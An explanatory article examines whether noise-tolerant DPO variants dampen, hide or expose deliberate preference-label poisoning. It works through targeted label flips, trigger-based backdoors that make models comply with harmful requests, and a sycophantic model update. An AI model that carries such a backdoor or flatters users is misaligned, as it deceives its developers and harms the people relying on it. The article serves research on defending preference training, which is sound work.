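# Whether noise-tolerant preference training conceals or exposes adversarial feedback

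## How does an honest labelling error differ from an attack?

Developers build a language model in two broad steps. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust the model to make its answers useful and safe. Much of that adjustment relies on comparisons, in which a person or another model reads a prompt with two responses and labels the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the label form a preference pair.

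Some preference labels are wrong because labellers hurry, misread, or lack the knowledge a question calls for. Noise-tolerant training methods alter preference training to reduce the harm from these errors. But someone may also reverse or add labels on purpose to change what the finished model does, which is called poisoning. Few noise-tolerant methods were designed with poisoning in mind. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, observe that earlier work on robust preference training mainly addresses random noise or shifts in the data. Whether noise-tolerant methods also protect against an attacker, or instead help the attacker, depends on how each kind of error affects the training calculations.

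### From a choice between two answers to a training signal

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives each response a score and sets the probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B at σ(score of A − score of B). Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way.

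A reward model is a neural network that produces such scores. Developers fit it to the preference pairs by minimising −log σ(score of preferred response − score of rejected response), then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses while keeping it close to the original model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this approach to train simulated robots and players of Atari games from people's choices between short video clips.

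Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model's own probabilities can supply the scores. DPO compares the model in training with a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before preference training. For each response it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. The margin z is the difference between these logarithms, multiplied by a constant β that governs how tightly training holds the model to the reference:

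z = β × (log-ratio of the preferred response − log-ratio of the rejected response)

loss = −log σ(z)

The margin is positive if training has so far moved the model towards the response labelled "preferred", and negative if it has moved the model towards the other response.

Suppose a user reports chest pain. Response A advises emergency care, response B advises rest and herbal tea, and the labeller prefers A. Suppose also, with illustrative figures, that β is 0.1 and that training has so far raised the log-probability of A by 6 and lowered that of B by 4. Then z = 0.1 × (6 + 4) = 1, and the loss is −log σ(1), or 0.31. The label's next adjustment to the model is proportional to the gradient factor σ(−z), which is 0.27 here.

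If the label is reversed, the margin becomes −1, the loss rises to 1.31, and the gradient factor becomes 0.73. The wrong label's gradient is about 2.7 times as large as the right label's and points in the opposite direction. If the model had been surer of A, with a margin of 3, the factors would be 0.05 for the right label and 0.95 for the wrong one, a ratio of about twenty to one. This weighting concentrates training on the pairs where the model disagrees with the label. Rafailov and colleagues consider it important because, in their experiments, a version without it could make the language model degenerate. But the weight is the same whether the model or the label is wrong, which is largely why noise-tolerant methods exist.

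### Who supplies the labels

Contract workers have done this job from the start. Those who worked for Christiano and colleagues read a task description of one or two sentences, compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, and spent three to five seconds on the average pair. The trade is now much larger and more specialised. Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them". One worker in that article was interviewed by an AI, underwent a background check and had monitoring software installed. Her managers referred to the company whose model she was training only as "the client".

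Such checks make it harder for an outsider to get in, but not impossible. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts on AI-training platforms, including Outlier, which belongs to the data company Scale AI. A buyer gets in under the name of someone who has already passed the checks.

Users of finished products also supply labels, so an outsider needs little more than an ordinary account to submit them. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the training material and states that chats may enter training when a user presses a thumbs or feedback button. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with only this access, who chooses the prompts and votes on the responses, all of which the model writes.

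AI judges are the remaining source. A developer writes criteria and has a model apply them to pairs of responses. An outsider cannot sign up as the judge, and would have to influence it through the text it reads or the data that trained it. Bought or downloaded datasets can mix labels from all these sources. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) points out that RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) needs so many pairs that developers commonly turn to public collections. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model's owner usually lacks the full history of its preference data, regardless of whether people or other models produced the labels.

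### Four models of error, from easiest to hardest

Any method that tolerates wrong labels needs some assumption about where they come from. The simplest is the random flip, in which every label has the same chance of being wrong, whatever effect the error would have. Christiano and colleagues built a version of this into their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. Half of all random answers are right, so this produces 5% wrong labels even when one clip is plainly better. Bradley–Terry alone predicts almost no errors on such pairs, but Christiano and colleagues argued that real people have a constant chance of making a mistake. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that they did not say how they chose 10%, and fits the rate to data instead.

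Errors that depend on the labeller are harder to handle, because a single error rate can't describe both a careful worker and one who is guessing. Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, trace this idea to the statisticians Dawid and Skene, who gave each labeller a hidden table of error probabilities. When there are only two responses to choose from, one number, the labeller's reliability, can replace the table. The differences between labellers can be extreme. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, reports that contributors to a Scale AI programme for Google submitted gibberish, false information and machine-written reasoning over eleven months in 2023 and 2024. Many of the spammers were paid for this work, which was bad but not aimed at any target.

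Errors may also depend on the pair being compared. Some pairs are close, and others tempt most people towards the same wrong answer. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based training, includes a simulated short-sighted labeller who gives more weight to the end of a clip. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a reward signal in an update to GPT-4o. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift, alongside other changes made at the same time. Honest errors can therefore lean in one direction without anyone planning it, which makes them harder to distinguish from an attack than the random-flip model suggests.

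The hardest case is the adversary, which Dawson and Polikar define as a bad-faith labeller who works out the likeliest answer and then submits the second likeliest. With two responses, that means always choosing the worse one. Because this labeller corrupts every label they give, they leave an obvious pattern of disagreement. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a more selective attacker, who knows the whole dataset and reverses labels only where doing so leads the model toward a particular target behaviour. An attack budget limits this attacker to at most K flips. A targeted flip is a label that someone reverses for its effect on the trained model.

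### Why the same error rate can produce different models

A hypothetical dataset contains 1,000 preference pairs, each with an obviously better response. Sixty pairs concern chest pain, with one response advising emergency care and the other advising staying at home. In one copy, random errors reverse 50 labels; in another, an attacker reverses 50 labels, all among the chest-pain pairs. Both copies have a 5% error rate. The table gives the outcome for a simple Bradley–Terry reward model with one adjustable score for "advises emergency care". This is an illustrative calculation, not a published result.

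| | Random flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among all 1,000 pairs | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong labels among the 60 chest-pain pairs | about 3 | 50 |
| Wrong labels among the other 940 pairs | about 47 | 0 |
| Fitted probability that emergency care is the better advice | about 95% | about 17% |

Random errors would almost never produce the right-hand column. They would average about 3 among the sixty pairs, with a standard deviation of less than 2, and it would take more than 30 to reverse the majority. Outside the chest-pain questions, the attacked copy has fewer wrong labels than the copy with random errors.

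In their paper on attacks, Yang and colleagues give the general reason using log-linear DPO, a simplified setting in which fixed features of a response determine its probability. In this setting, reversing one label changes the gradient, the direction and size of the training step, by a fixed vector that depends on the pair and on β but not on the model's current state. This is because the gradient factors for a label and its reversal always sum to one, as 0.27 and 0.73 do in the chest-pain example. The effects of several flips therefore add as vectors, and an attacker can choose which vectors to add. The sum of 50 vectors of equal length is typically about seven times as long as one of them if their directions are unrelated (√50 ≈ 7), but fifty times as long if they all point the same way. In a full neural network, the shift from each flip changes as the model changes, so the effects do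 not add as simply.

Random flips have a systematic effect. They weaken every preference in the data by about the same proportion, because each one reverses a label that was probably right. In the example, the net vote for emergency care falls from 60 to 54, a factor of 1 − 2 × 0.05. A developer who knows the error rate can correct for this, as the DPO variant rDPO does, but the correction doesn't work against 50 flips concentrated in one part of the data.

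How much of this an attacker can carry out depends on their access. Someone who can edit the stored file could reach all sixty chest-pain pairs. If ten honest workers had labelled 100 pairs each, the damage could amount to five errors per worker, just as in the random copy, and a method that tracks only each worker's error rate would not detect a difference. Two colluding workers (labellers who follow a shared plan) would see only about 12 of the sixty if the developer hands out pairs at random. Random assignment doesn't limit product users in this way, since they write their own prompts.

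### Flips, injected pairs and backdoors

Attack papers differ in what they let the attacker change. In label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels on existing comparisons, so the prompts, the responses and the dataset's size stay the same. In injection, the attacker adds new pairs. Baumgärtner and colleagues study injection meant to make a model mention a chosen entity favourably or unfavourably. The user in the work of Hillel and colleagues also injects pairs, but cannot write the responses. A defence that assumes K flips in a fixed dataset offers no automatic guarantee against K additions.

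A backdoor is defined by the attacker's aim, which is for the model to behave normally until a trigger, such as a word, phrase, style or topic, appears in the prompt. The attacker can plant one by flipping labels or injecting pairs. Fu and colleagues test two kinds. In the first, they swap the preferred and rejected responses in pairs whose prompts contain the trigger, so that the trigger makes the model, for example, less truthful. In the second, they edit the preferred response to include a brand or a political figure. They score each attack on how much behaviour changes when the trigger is present and how little it changes when the trigger is absent. They also note that a swap is more covert when the two responses are of similar overall quality. A reviewer who looks at such a pair alone would take the swapped label for an ordinary difference of opinion.

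### What training can do to an attack

Noise-tolerant training can affect an attack in four ways. It dampens the attack if, compared with ordinary training on the same poisoned labels, it produces a model closer to the one that clean labels would have produced. It amplifies the attack if the model ends up further away, which can happen when a method gives the attacker's labels more weight than honest ones. It hides the attack if some of the effect survives but the signs that a developer would normally check disappear. It flags the attack if it points the developer to the suspect labels, pairs or labellers.

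One experiment suggests that preference training can hide an attack. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from example answers, so that a set phrase made it comply with harmful requests. Preference training on clean data then cut the attack's success rate to nearly zero. A developer who tested the model then would have concluded that the backdoor was gone. But when the researchers also poisoned a small share of the reward model's training data, the backdoor returned, although this second poison achieved little alone. They infer that clean training had deactivated the backdoor without removing it. The experiment used ordinary training methods, so it doesn't show how often noise-tolerant ones have the same effect.

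These outcomes can overlap. A method that halves an attack's effect has dampened the attack, but may also have made the effect too small for the developer's tests to detect.

The defence that Yang and colleagues propose is the clearest example of dampening without flagging. It ranks all pairs by how strongly reversing the label would shift training, then drops the top K, where K is the largest number of flips the developer expects. The ranking is the same whichever response is labelled "preferred", so the method would drop the same pairs if nobody had tampered with the dataset. It can limit the damage, but its designers say it does not try to identify the attacked samples, so a developer who uses it does not learn whether an attack took place. The account that supplied the false labels stays open, and its labels are also used to train the next model, perhaps with a method that lacks this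 protection.

Flagging suspicious labels has the opposite weakness. If a developer finds fifty of them in an audit after training, they know where to look and whom to question, but the model still gives the wrong advice about chest pain until someone retrains it.

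## How do noise-tolerant methods decide which labels to trust?

Noise-tolerant methods train on the same labels as ordinary DPO, with no indication of which ones are wrong. The simplest methods assume one error rate for the whole dataset and adjust every label by the same rule. Others reduce the influence of pairs with a high loss, which they treat as a sign that the label may be wrong. More recent methods estimate the probability that each label is correct, using the labeller's record, the features of the pair or the margin. Researchers have tested most of these methods on randomly flipped labels, the kind of error that the simpler methods assume.

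In the formulas below, ℓ(z) is the ordinary DPO loss, −log σ(z).

### Correcting for an assumed error rate

Random flips weaken every preference, as the previous section explained, and *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives by how much. If careful labellers would choose response A 90% of the time and 20% of the labels are flipped at random, a DPO model that fits the data perfectly gives A a probability of only 74%.

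In 2023 Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, proposed a way to allow for this in the loss. Conservative DPO, or cDPO, applies a standard technique called label smoothing. It treats each label as right with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε, where ε is the assumed error rate:

cDPO loss = (1 − ε) ℓ(z) + ε ℓ(−z)

The gradient factor, which sets how strongly a label affects the model, becomes σ(−z) − ε. With ε = 0.1, training raises the probability of the labelled preference until it reaches 90%, and lowers it if it goes above that. This keeps the model from becoming overconfident about any label, including the wrong ones. But the flips have already weakened the preferences in the data, and smoothing weakens them further. In the example above, smoothing with ε = 0.2 would lower the fitted probability from 74% to about 64% (a calculation from the formula, not a published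 result).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the sign of the second term and rescale the result. Their method is rDPO:

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) ℓ(z) − ε ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

This loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over random flips equals the loss on the correct label. If a pair's correct label has margin z, the loss is as written with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε the label is reversed, which swaps z and −z. In the average of the two cases, the ℓ(−z) terms cancel because their coefficients are −ε(1 − ε) and +ε(1 − ε). The coefficients of ℓ(z) add up to (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, and the denominator cancels that factor, leaving ℓ(z).

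The chest-pain example from the previous section illustrates this result. The margin was 1, and the gradient factor was 0.27 for the right label and 0.73 for the reversed one. With ε = 0.1, rDPO raises these to 0.39 and 0.86. If nine labels in ten are right, the average push towards the right answer is 0.9 × 0.39 − 0.1 × 0.86, or about 0.27, the same as with clean labels. Ordinary DPO on the same noisy labels would average 0.17.

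rDPO achieves this without singling out any label. It adds the same amount, ε/(1 − 2ε), to every gradient factor, so a wrong label pushes the model harder in the wrong direction than it would under DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this, and rely on the right labels to outnumber the wrong ones. The proof therefore needs every label to have the same chance of reversal, whatever the pair, and that chance must be below one half. The concentrated flips in the earlier chest-pain example do not meet these conditions.

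The developer must also know the error rate, ε. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that they do, and suggest choosing it by cross-validation in practice. Even with the right value, their theory implies that, for a simplified class of models, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO would need with clean labels, which is 1.6 times as many at a 10% error rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

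In the main test, the language model GPT-2 Large continued the openings of film reviews from IMDb, and a separate classifier scored how positive the results were. Each of the 10,000 training pairs had a clear winner before random flips reversed 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, the mean score was 0.99 with rDPO, the same as with DPO on clean labels. On the flipped labels, DPO scored 0.88 and cDPO scored 0.83. Applying the same correction to a reward model raised the final score from 0.78 to 0.94.

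Later results are less favourable. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with cDPO and rDPO, giving both methods the true flip rate. They compared the responses with those of a model trained by DPO on clean labels, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. With 30% of labels flipped at random, DPO won 34.5% of the comparisons, rDPO 40.0% and cDPO 29.9%. Even with the exact flip rate, rDPO recovered about a third of the win rate lost to the flips, and cDPO recovered none.

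### Treating a high loss as a warning sign

Neural networks tend to learn patterns that hold across many examples before they memorise the exceptions, as *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) notes in explaining its method. A label that still has a high loss after some training may therefore be wrong. Ordinary DPO updates the model more strongly on high-loss pairs, while the methods in this group reduce the update or drop the pair.

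Dr. DPO, short for "distributionally robustifying DPO", does this with a weight for each pair. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, replace the average loss with

Dr. DPO loss = −β′ log [average of exp(−ℓ(z)/β′)]

which multiplies each pair's gradient by a label weight proportional to exp(−ℓ(z)/β′). The weights average 1 over the dataset. The setting β′ controls how sharply they fall as the loss rises. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs, one with a loss of 0.1 and one, wrongly labelled, with a loss of 1.0. When β′ is 0.1, the first gets a weight of about 2 and the second almost nothing.

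The default of β′ = 1 is much gentler. The label weight is then proportional to σ(z), the probability that the model gives to the label. Multiplying this weight by the usual gradient factor σ(−z) gives a push proportional to σ(z)σ(−z), which is the same for a label and its reversal. In the chest-pain example, a wrong label would push exactly as hard as a right one, whereas under DPO it would push 2.7 times as hard. (This too is a calculation from the formula.) The name Dr. DPO is a little misleading, because the method emphasises the pairs that the model already fits. Distributionally robust optimisation usually trains a model on the least favourable reweighting of its data, which emphasises the hardest examples.

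Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on about 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, using the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia. With 40% of labels flipped at random, the model trained with Dr. DPO picked the better of two test responses 58.8% of the time, compared with 57.1% for rDPO and 55.2% for DPO. When GPT-4 compared newly written responses with the preferred ones in the dataset, Dr. DPO won 61.7% of the comparisons and DPO won 49.0%, a much larger gap. But Dr. DPO had won only 56.7% with no added flips, so its responses apparently improved as its labels got worse. Its accuracy on test pairs fell from 66.2% to 58.8% over the same range, which makes the win rates hard to trust.

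Dr. DPO does not take an error rate as an input, but Wu and colleagues found that the best value of β′ falls as the share of flipped labels rises.

ROPO uses a gentler loss and also removes suspect examples. Liang and colleagues add a second term, σ(−z), to the DPO loss and give it α times the weight. This term cannot exceed 1 however badly a label fits, while the DPO loss grows without limit. Because σ(z) and σ(−z) sum to one, random flips at rate η change the term's average from σ(−z) to (1 − 2η)σ(−z) + η. The same model minimises both as long as η is below one half, so the term tolerates random flips without a correction.

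This tolerance makes it harder to preserve graded preferences, because the second term alone would turn a 60% preference into certainty. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly for that reason, and suggest that preserving graded preferences may help avoid discrimination against minorities. With their setting of α = 14, a label influences training most when the model has roughly no preference between the two responses. As the model contradicts the label more strongly, that influence falls to a quarter of its maximum.

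Between rounds of training, ROPO ranks the pairs by loss and drops a fixed share with the highest losses, normally 20%. To try to save the discarded prompts, it has the model write new responses to each one, pairs them with the original responses, marks the originals as preferred, and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the dataset. Liang and colleagues checked the filter on a summarisation task with Llama-2-7B. Random flips made up 60% of the pairs with the highest ROPO losses, so 40% of the pairs it removed had correct labels. When they ranked pairs by DPO loss instead, flips made up about 34% of the pairs with the highest losses.

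When Mistral-7B was trained to summarize Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred ROPO's summaries to the dataset's own in 79.0% of cases with no added flips and 75.8% with 40% flips. DPO fell from 63.0% to 49.6%. Part of ROPO's lead may come from the extra pairs it generates, since it was already 16 points ahead without added noise. In Liang and colleagues' breakdown on a dialogue dataset with 40% flips, the new loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, filtering added another 1.7 points, and the new responses lowered the result slightly. This suggests that the loss contributed more than filtering, although they call filtering the most effective component.

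Under ROPO, a strongly contradicted label keeps some influence until the filter removes it. Hölder-DPO, which Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne introduced in 2025, uses what statisticians call a redescending loss, in which a pair's effect on the model grows with the disagreement between label and model up to a point, then shrinks until extreme outliers have no effect. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *RE-PO* that the method does not require a known error rate, and Luo and colleagues add that the same loss can locate mislabelled pairs. Cao and colleagues also tested it on data without added flips, using AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges responses against reference answers. On Mistral-7B, Hölder-DPO had a win rate of 30.1% and DPO 28.5%, but on Llama-3-8B, Hölder-DPO had 39.3% and DPO 40.8%.

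Besides loss, noise-tolerant methods can use perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. Kong and colleagues based a method for correcting noisy preferences on it in 2024. Xu and colleagues use it as one clue among several, reasoning that people find high-perplexity text harder to follow and so make more mistakes judging it.

### Estimating whether a label is correct

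A surprising label from a careful worker deserves more credit than the same label from someone who guesses. But grading labellers normally requires an answer key. In 1979 Dawid and Skene, whose tables of error probabilities appeared in the previous section, published a method that works without one. It is an expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which starts from an initial guess and alternates between two steps until the results settle. One step grades the observers against the current estimate of the right answers, and the other uses those grades to weigh the observers' answers and update the estimate. In 2013 Chen and colleagues extended the idea to paired comparisons with a model called Crowd-BT.

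RE-PO brings it to the training of language models. Cao and colleagues first posted the method as RPO and presented it under its present name at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It uses two quantities for each label. One is p, the probability that the model in training gives to the labelled preference, which for DPO is σ(z). The other is η, the labeller's reliability. The first step of the algorithm combines them into the probability that the label is correct:

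w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

In the second step, the model trains on the label as given with weight w and on the reversed label with weight 1 − w. The labeller's reliability then becomes the average w of all their labels. In practice, the method works through small batches, and each batch moves the reliability a tenth of the way towards its new value.

If the labeller in the chest-pain example has a reliability of 0.9 and the model favours emergency care by a margin of 1, the label for emergency care gets a w of 0.96. The reversed label still gets 0.77, because the labeller's high reliability outweighs the small margin against that label. With a margin of 3, the reversed label's w would be 0.31.

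In the classic setting, several observers judge the same case, so their judgments can be checked against each other. RE-PO can work with a single label per pair because it uses the model in place of the other observers. A high reliability estimate therefore means that a labeller usually agrees with the model, and it indicates accuracy only if the model is right. A later section considers how coordinated labellers can exploit this.

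The method's convergence theorem assumes that the model's probabilities already match the true preferences, a condition called perfect calibration, and that they are not all 50%. It also assumes that each update uses the full data. Under these assumptions, the estimated reliability of each labeller converges to the true value from any starting point between 0 and 1. Because the theorem takes an accurate model as given, it does not show that the model and the reliabilities will become accurate together. Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the algorithm to place high confidence in incorrect labels. They did not observe this in their experiments, which began with models that had already learned to follow instructions.

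The reliability estimates stayed close to the true values in tests on copies of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, with synthetic noise added and GPT-4o's judgements treated as correct. This held for one simulated labeller and for two, one of which became steadily less reliable.

RE-PO's headline gain comes from a different setting, where the training data had no added flips and no labeller identities. Adding RE-PO to DPO raised Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% to 35.5%. Without identities, Cao and colleagues treated every label as the work of one virtual annotator, so the 7-point gain cannot come from telling good labellers from bad ones. The gain also depended on the starting value for reliability. A value of 0.9 produced the 35.5% win rate, while 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 all produced about 31%.

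One test used RE-PO as designed on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified human labellers. The win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B. RE-PO rated most labellers as highly reliable and a minority as much less reliable.

Cao and colleagues write that training turns towards the opposite preference when w approaches zero. Their formulas imply a narrower condition, although this is a derivation from them, not a published finding. With freshly computed weights, RE-PO's gradient factor for DPO equals w − p, which is positive whenever η, the labeller's estimated reliability, is above one half. So RE-PO reduces the influence of a suspicious label but still moves the model towards it, unless that reliability drops below 50%.

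The next table applies the formulas to an illustrative pair on which the model firmly favours the right answer. It compares the push from the right label, with a margin of 3, to the push from the reversed label, with a margin of −3. The methods scale their losses differently, so only the ratios in the last column are comparable between rows.

| Method and setting | Push from the right label | Push from the reversed label | Reversed ÷ right |
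|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.85 | none (right label pulls back) |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.17 | 1.08 | 6.2 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1, before averaging | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| ROPO, α = 14, before filtering | 0.17 | 0.39 | 2.3 |
| RE-PO, η = 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 6.2 |

Every method in the table except cDPO narrows the gap, but at these settings a reversed label still pushes the model at least as hard as a correct one under every method. Correct labels protect the model by outnumbering the reversed ones.

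### From labellers to individual pairs

Luo and colleagues point out that several of these methods share one model, in which the probability of the observed label is ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p), where η is the reliability of the label. cDPO and rDPO approximate or correct for the version with a single η for the whole dataset, while Crowd-BT uses a separate η for each labeller. One reliability per labeller cannot describe a person who is accurate on short answers and careless with long ones. Two further methods let η vary from pair to pair.

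FA-DPO, the method of Xu and colleagues, uses logistic regression to predict a flip probability ε for each pair, so η is 1 − ε. The regression's inputs are the length of the responses, their perplexity and the model's implicit rewards for them. Training alternates between the regression and the language model. A pair with a flip probability of 50% has no effect on the language model, and above 50% the pair's gradient reverses, so the model learns the opposite preference. FA-DPO doesn't require labeller identities or a known error rate, but it works only if these features predict the errors. Its convergence proof, like RE-PO's, assumes that the language model's preference probabilities are already accurate.

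Xu and colleagues set up a random logistic model of the features and reversed the labels to which it gave the highest flip probabilities, rather than flipping labels at random. To make the test harder, they let FA-DPO use only response length to predict the errors. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels reversed, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model identified the better response in 70.8% of test pairs when trained with FA-DPO. The figure was 51.9% with DPO, 54.1% with ROPO and 47.7% with rDPO, which is slightly below chance.

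These results show how much the older methods depend on errors being independent of content. They probably overstate FA-DPO's advantage, because the errors were simulated with the same kind of model that FA-DPO uses to predict them. The methods also differed less in the quality of their written responses than in accuracy. On the same data, a language model preferred FA-DPO's responses to the starting model's in 69.8% of cases, and DPO's in 64.4%.

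RW-DPO, which Luo and colleagues published in October 2026, drops the features and gives every pair its own label weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 means ordinary DPO, one half means that the label has no effect, and 0 means that training treats it as reversed. With as many unknown weights as pairs, the data alone could not determine the answer, so the method charges a penalty for distrust:

cost of a pair = −log [wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)] + penalty(−log w)

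The penalty is zero at w = 1 and rises to a finite limit as w falls. A label that matches the model's ranking, or contradicts it only mildly, therefore keeps a weight of exactly 1. Stronger disagreement lowers the weight, and further passes can lower it again, in some cases to exactly 0. RW-DPO divides the margins by a measure of their spread when computing the weights, because margins grow during training and would otherwise lower the weights of more and more labels.

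Luo and colleagues start with an ordinary DPO fit so that training begins close to the solution that trusts most labels. This matters because the data would fit equally well if someone reversed every label and replaced every weight w with 1 − w. Only the penalty favours the first solution over the reversed one.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any method with one label per pair. If a label is equally likely to be intact or reversed, even a developer who knows the true preference probabilities perfectly will misjudge which it is with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the true margin. The error rate is close to 50% when the margin is near zero, 27% at a margin of 1, and 5% at a margin of 3. Identifying every flip in a dataset of n pairs requires margins of order log n, or about 10 for 20,000 pairs, at which point practically everyone would agree on the better response.

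Their simulations support this. When flips affected only clear-cut pairs, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and less than 1% of the correct labels. It did much worse with language models. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels flipped at random, RW-DPO flagged only 30–31% of the flips, along with 11–13% of the correct labels, so at most half of its flags were right. It also did not reverse any labels in these runs, because the chosen settings kept the weights of flagged pairs above one half. The paper's theorems on recovering flips do not cover those settings.

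Even so, RW-DPO won 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% of comparisons with clean-label DPO as the flip rate rose, while DPO's win rate fell from 45.9% to 34.5%. PLC-DPO, another 2026 method, which mixes each label with its reversal according to the margin, did equally well on average. But PLC-DPO spread its correction evenly, so flipped pairs received no more of it than their share of the data, whereas RW-DPO corrected less overall and applied 26–51% of its correction to flipped pairs. A method can therefore produce a good model from noisy labels while giving the developer little or no idea which labels were wrong.

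### What the methods require and which errors they have faced

The table lists the assumption behind each method, the information it requires and the main kinds of error the papers discussed here tested it on.

| Method | Assumption about errors | What the developer supplies | Errors in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | Every label has the same chance of being wrong | Error rate ε | Random flips and feature-dependent flips, both up to 40% |
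| rDPO | The same | Error rate ε | Random flips and feature-dependent flips, both up to 40% |
| Dr. DPO | Wrong labels have higher losses | Strength of the weighting, β′ | Random flips, up to 40% |
| ROPO | Equal chance of error; wrong labels have higher losses | Share of pairs to discard; α | Random flips and feature-dependent flips, both up to 40% |
| Hölder-DPO | Wrong labels are extreme outliers | No error rate | Existing errors only, in the comparison by Cao and colleagues |
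| RE-PO | Each labeller has a fixed reliability | Starting reliability; labeller identities where available | Existing errors; random noise to check the reliability estimates |
| FA-DPO | Measurable features of a pair predict errors | Features of each pair | Simulated flips that depend on features |
| RW-DPO | Most labels are right, and so, roughly, is the first DPO fit | Two settings for when to distrust a label | Random flips, up to 30%; feature-dependent flips in simulations |

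Only RE-PO uses labeller identities, and it can run without them. None of the training formulas requires clean labels, but a developer still has to choose ε, β′ or the share of pairs to discard. In their simulations, Luo and colleagues tuned every method on clean validation data. A developer without such data must guess these settings or tune them on labels with the same errors as the training set.

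Two of the papers cite deliberate interference as a reason for their work. Cao and colleagues list adversarial feedback among the sources of wrong labels, along with inattention and varying expertise. Xu and colleagues mention attacks on datasets and people who maliciously alter annotations. Neither paper reports an experiment with an attacker. In the FA-DPO tests, the label flips depend on the content of the pairs, which makes them more like an attack than random flips, but nobody chose them for their effect on the trained model.

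Luo and colleagues' main theorem allows the wrong labels to fall on any pairs, not just random ones, provided that the first DPO fit already points in roughly the right direction. They warn that a minority of flips tied to particular features can be enough to violate that condition.

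## How much damage can deliberately chosen labels do under ordinary training?

Attacks on ordinary DPO, or on an ordinary reward model followed by reinforcement learning, provide a baseline for judging how noise-tolerant methods cope with an attacker. In published experiments, some attacks have succeeded by corrupting as little as 0.5% of the labels, while others have needed 25%. The difference depends largely on whether the attack uses a trigger and whether the attacker can choose which pairs to corrupt.

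### Corrupting the reward model and corrupting the finished model

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker who works as a labeller. The attacker writes harmful requests that contain a secret trigger word, then marks the more harmful response as the better one. The attacker wants a model that refuses harmful requests unless the word is present. Rando and Tramèr simulated this attack by altering part of Anthropic's harmlessness dataset, which has about 42,500 pairs, and training LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

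Poisoning a small share of the training data was enough to make the reward model favour the harmful response more often than not when the trigger was present. When trained on clean data, the 7-billion-parameter version scored the safer response higher in 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. Poisoning 212 pairs, or 0.5% of the data, reduced its accuracy on prompts with the trigger to 42.5%, and poisoning 5% reduced it to 28%. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed at about 74%, so a developer who checked only ordinary test pairs would have seen nothing wrong.

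Corrupting the finished language model took more poisoned data. Rando and Tramèr trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes high-scoring responses more likely. At both model sizes, the backdoor appeared only when the attacker controlled about 5% of the data. Controlling 3% was enough if PPO made two passes over the prompts instead of one, or if all the poisoned examples concerned murder, but the murder backdoor transferred poorly to other topics.

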